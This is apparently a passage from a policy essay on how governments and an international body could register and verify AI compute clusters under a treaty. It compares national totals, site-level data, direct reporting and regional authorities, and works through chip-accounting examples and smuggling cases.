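Governments would also have a stronger way to make companies report. Belfield suggests that governments let only companies that accept oversight buy large numbers of advanced chips. An AI company would fear losing its supply of chips far more than the $9,624 penalty an American chemical company risks for a missing declaration.

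However, passing the necessary law could take years. MIRI's draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the US chemical weapons statute and the Commerce Department's regulations as a precedent for binding private companies to a treaty. But the first American industry declaration under those rules was almost three years late.

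A delay like that would matter more for AI. The computing power used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). At that rate it would grow 64-fold in three years, so a limit set when the treaty was signed could be out of date before the first declaration arrived.

Once the law exists, collecting the data should be fairly simple. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer used, for how long and how the machines were connected, to bill customers and run the service. Companies that use their own clusters don't bill anyone, but they presumably have inventories and electricity bills.

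The authority would still have to decide who files when different companies own the building, run the machines and rent them. One workable rule would require whoever controls the machines to declare them and the building's owner to list its tenants. The authority could then compare the declarations with the tenant list to find any operator that hadn't filed.

### What a national total would hide

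Suppose a country has 290,000 H100s. One company has 120,000 at a single site, and another has 120,000 spread evenly over four sites. The last 50,000 are at a sixth site, whose owner rents them to a foreign developer.

The government wants to know which of these clusters could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations within six months. This is five times the size of run that companies would have had to report under the BIS proposal of 2024. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second, and a real training run might reach 40 percent of that speed. The time in seconds is therefore:

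**5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4)**

| Cluster | Chips | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| The single large site | 120,000 | 122 days |
| Each of the four smaller sites | 30,000 | 488 days |
| The rented site | 50,000 | 293 days |

Only the large site can finish in time on its own. An international body that received just the national total could not tell this. The same 290,000 chips could be in one cluster, which would finish the run in 50 days, or in 29 unconnected clusters of 10,000, each of which would need four years.

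A list of sites would identify the large cluster, and inspectors could check much of that list by satellite. At about one kilowatt per chip, even the 30,000-chip sites would draw about 30 megawatts, and satellite checks become unreliable only well below that level.

But a list that gave only locations and chip counts could also mislead. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training will let many data centres act as one. If the second company connected its four sites and lost a quarter of their speed, it would finish the run in about 163 days, also within the six months. The register therefore has to show who controls each site and how fast the links between sites are.

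The rented chips create a similar problem across borders. The foreign developer might rent another 70,000 chips in a third country, which would give it 120,000 in all. Each host government would see only the chips rented in its own country. An international body could add the two totals if both governments named the customer.

### Matching shipments with declared chips

National totals are more useful for checking trade. Suppose exporting countries have declared shipping a total of 300,000 H100s to a country that makes no such chips. If that country has declared only 290,000, that leaves 10,000 to explain.

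Ten thousand H100s are too many to ignore. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would have cost roughly $310 million. A single cluster of 10,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 293 days, and it would be close to the size below which satellites start to miss data centres.

Part of the gap could come from the way governments keep their records. BIS's licence applications and export filings show how many chips companies have shipped over time, but not how many are at a site today (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). However, as of September 2026, BIS required inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in its Validated End-User programme.

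To explain the gap, the national authority would need something like a nuclear plant's material balance:

**Expected stock = chips received − chips re-exported − chips destroyed**

It might find that 3,000 of the missing chips had failed and been scrapped. Another 4,000 could be in a warehouse until a new building is ready, and 2,000 could be in university clusters too small to declare. That would leave 1,000 unaccounted for.

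Chips are separate objects, like the fuel elements in a power reactor, so measurement error can't explain the last 1,000. If the register contained serial numbers, the authority could ask the buyers about those particular chips. The authority would also need proof that the 3,000 failed chips had been destroyed, since an owner could write off working chips and sell them. Under MIRI's draft, broken chips count as working ones until the international technical body certifies their destruction.

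The 300,000 figure may be wrong. Some buyers get their chips from Nvidia or a server maker, and others from resellers, many of them small firms. An exporter may know only the first buyer, so it could declare a shipment to this country that a reseller then sent elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald think checks of export documents would work mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, because people can forge the documents.

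*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests checking customs data for chip imports far above what a region's declared sites need, but notes that a country could evade this check by making its own chips or using older ones. For a country with its own chip industry, inspectors would need production figures too.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chip makers report their production, specifications and sales to an internationally coordinated body. The 300,000 figure would then come from the sellers and the 290,000 figure from the importing government, so no single government would supply both. Direct reporting looks practical because so few companies make the chips, although a government could pressure a chip maker in its own country.

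### Protecting, sending and checking the data

A compute register would contain commercial secrets, such as which developer rents how many chips from which cloud company. It could also help spies and saboteurs choose targets. The location of a very large data centre is rarely secret, so customers' names and exact chip counts probably need the most protection.

Ansari reports a warning that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse the register. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) worry that verification could centralise information and power. One of their remedies is to limit verification to large-scale computing. Another sensible safeguard would be to ban the use of the data for other purposes, as Germany does for chemical declarations.

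Governments would also have to agree on what other countries may see. The OPCW circulates redacted declarations to its members, while the IAEA generally does not share the information it receives with other states. Rivals would probably prefer the IAEA's rule for their own data, but they might not trust an international body to judge the other side. MIRI's draft would give the United States and China information about declared training runs so that each could check for itself.

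Sending the data is the easiest task. The IAEA and the OPCW already have encrypted channels that a compute body could copy. Britain's nuclear regulator sent the IAEA about 500,000 lines of data in 2025, so a list of 290,000 serial numbers is also manageable.

Inspectors can't check the list just by counting the chips at a site. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme replaced equipment that had already left with non-working copies of servers that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, examine the stickers and check the identity of the people they meet.

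They also describe two methods that don't require a visit. BIS could ask a user at short notice to return a few randomly chosen chips, which the user couldn't do if it had sold them. Or a trusted server could send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds must be less than about 600 kilometres from the server. The timing method is of little use for chips that are still in a warehouse or on a ship.

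All these checks require a capable national authority. In the United States, that authority would probably be BIS, which had a relatively small budget and outdated technology as of July 2026. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect this to be enough. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work.

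### The case for two layers

No international body can compel companies to file Krawec's hardware reports. Governments could create a body with that power, but each would still have to pass a law requiring its companies to comply. Passing those laws would be much of the legal work that two-layer reporting requires.

Inspectors also need the government's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues list data centre inspections among the methods that require the country to grant access. A national authority that already knows the site and its operator can arrange the visit, as chemical authorities do. Baker and colleagues write that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. A compute treaty with that rule would be stricter than the US chemical weapons statute, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

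Governments can start a register before there is a treaty. Malaysia is planning one for its own reasons, and Belfield's plan also begins with national rules. If governments agreed early on a common format and way of counting chips, they could avoid the kind of translation that Britain has to do on its nuclear accounts for the IAEA.

Precedents also exist for an international body that supervises governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites the organisations for civil aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering. These organisations monitor whether governments have adopted good rules and, in some cases, check whether governments enforce them.

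Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist arrangements that give chip-producing states, mainly the United States, control over their computing infrastructure. These countries may be more willing to accept a register that their own officials run.

A weaker argument for two layers is that each company would have to deal with only one authority. This is true of a chemical firm with one plant, but a cloud company with data centres in ten countries would have to report to ten national authorities, perhaps with ten sets of forms. Reporting directly to an international body, which could use a single set of forms, might well mean less paperwork for the largest operators.

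### Objections and replies

Direct reporting is much more practical for compute than it would be for chemicals because there are few operators. Belfield and BIS both expected no more than 15 companies to be involved, and an international office could easily handle filings from that many.

However, having few companies to deal with reduces the office's workload without giving it any power over them. The number of companies would rise quickly if the reporting threshold fell, because smaller companies and universities would have to report. While the number is small, companies can easily send the same file to two places, so governments don't have to choose between the two designs for the largest clusters.

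A more serious objection is that the governments passing on companies' declarations would be rivals, and some would own or use the clusters themselves. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to cheat will come from well-resourced states. Most declarants in the chemical and nuclear systems are civilian businesses, but an AI cluster could switch between training commercial and military models from month to month.

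Governments are also likely to want exemptions. The US chemical rules and the EU's data centre database both exempt defence sites. If a compute treaty allowed similar exemptions without another way to report the data, a government could legally hide its most important cluster.

Direct reporting wouldn't solve this problem, any more than it would have in Iraq or Syria. Inspectors would need evidence from outside the government, such as chip sales records, satellite images and whistleblower reports.

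Direct reporting helps against a government that changes an honest company's figures. As with chemical and nuclear data, the remedy is for the company to also send a signed copy to the international body. The government could still order the company to lie in both copies, but it would then need the company's help.

The timetable for chemical declarations is too slow for AI. The 120,000-chip site in the example could perform 10²⁶ operations in 24 days, so a company could build the cluster, train a model and rent out the chips before the annual declaration was due.

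But two-layer reporting can happen more often than once a year. States send the IAEA monthly reports on changes in nuclear material, and Krawec notes that they can also voluntarily send some data every month or quarter that is required only once a year. MIRI's draft requires governments to update their registers at least every 90 days and to give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips.

Even with updates every 90 days, a 24-day training run could start and finish between two reports. More frequent reports would help, but a register mainly shows who has the means to train a large model. To learn what a cluster is doing, inspectors would need to monitor its use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that verifying rules for data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One of its schemes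 requires special hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, checked by all sides, that can process sensitive data without revealing it.

Cloud computing is probably the hardest case for two-layer reporting. Ansari points out that national rules can't cover computing power a company uses in another jurisdiction, and that a customer can split its work among several providers or countries. The government of the country where the chips are located may have no power over the developer, and the developer's own government may have no record of the chips.

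The IAEA's comparison of senders' and receivers' reports suggests a partial solution. The host country could declare that a developer rents 50,000 chips, and the developer's country could declare the same rental. Both governments would have to use the same identifier for the developer and recognize it behind any shell companies. The comparison would fail if either government didn't take part. An international body that received rental data directly from the large cloud companies would have an advantage, because each company could report its customers in every country at once.

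### Four possible designs

Governments could send only national totals, or pass on data for each site. They could let companies report directly to an international body, or give the job to a regional authority like Euratom or a reciprocal one like the Brazilian-Argentine agency, ABACC. The designs compare as follows:

| | National totals only | Site data through the state | Direct reporting | Regional or reciprocal authority |
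|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the international body identify the large cluster? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it receives the site data |
| Who can force a company to report? | Its government | Its government | Nobody, until states pass laws | The regional body if it has powers like the European Commission's; otherwise the governments |
| Could a government change a company's figures unnoticed? | Yes | Yes, unless the company also sends a copy | No, they don't pass through it | Less easily |
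| Are foreign rentals visible? | No | Yes, if both governments name the customer | Yes | Mainly within the group |
| Who sees company secrets? | The company's government | The government and the international body | The international body, and probably the government | The shared authority, and in a reciprocal system inspectors from the other country |
| Can it start before a global treaty? | Yes | The national part can | Only voluntarily | Yes, if a few states agree |

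National totals protect companies best but would be a poor basis for a treaty on large training runs. They would be adequate for small clusters, much as Britain reports its small users of scheduled chemicals only as part of a total. In the example, the 2,000 university chips could go into a total, with the six large sites listed separately.

Direct reporting would work best for chip makers and perhaps for the largest cloud companies. There are few of them, and inspectors could compare their figures with what governments declare. Direct reporting would be much less suitable for the thousands of smaller operators, which an international body would have trouble finding.

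A regional authority would make most sense in the European Union, where the Commission already receives some information about data centres and large models. The United States and China might prefer to inspect each other, as Argentina and Brazil do. Each would have strong reason to inspect carefully, but also to fear that the other's inspectors would steal its technology.

The two countries might also agree to overlook each other's violations. The IAEA separately checks ABACC's findings. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so other countries would have less protection if the two agreed to ignore the rules.

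For most countries, passing site data through the state looks like the best of the four designs, provided that operators of the largest clusters also send a signed copy to the international body. The government would still find operators, compel them to report and correct their mistakes, which are the jobs it does best. The international body could compare its copy with the government's version, and both with the chip makers' sales. These comparisons would not reveal a cluster of smuggled chips that the government was hiding, so the international body would also need the right to inspect undeclared sites.
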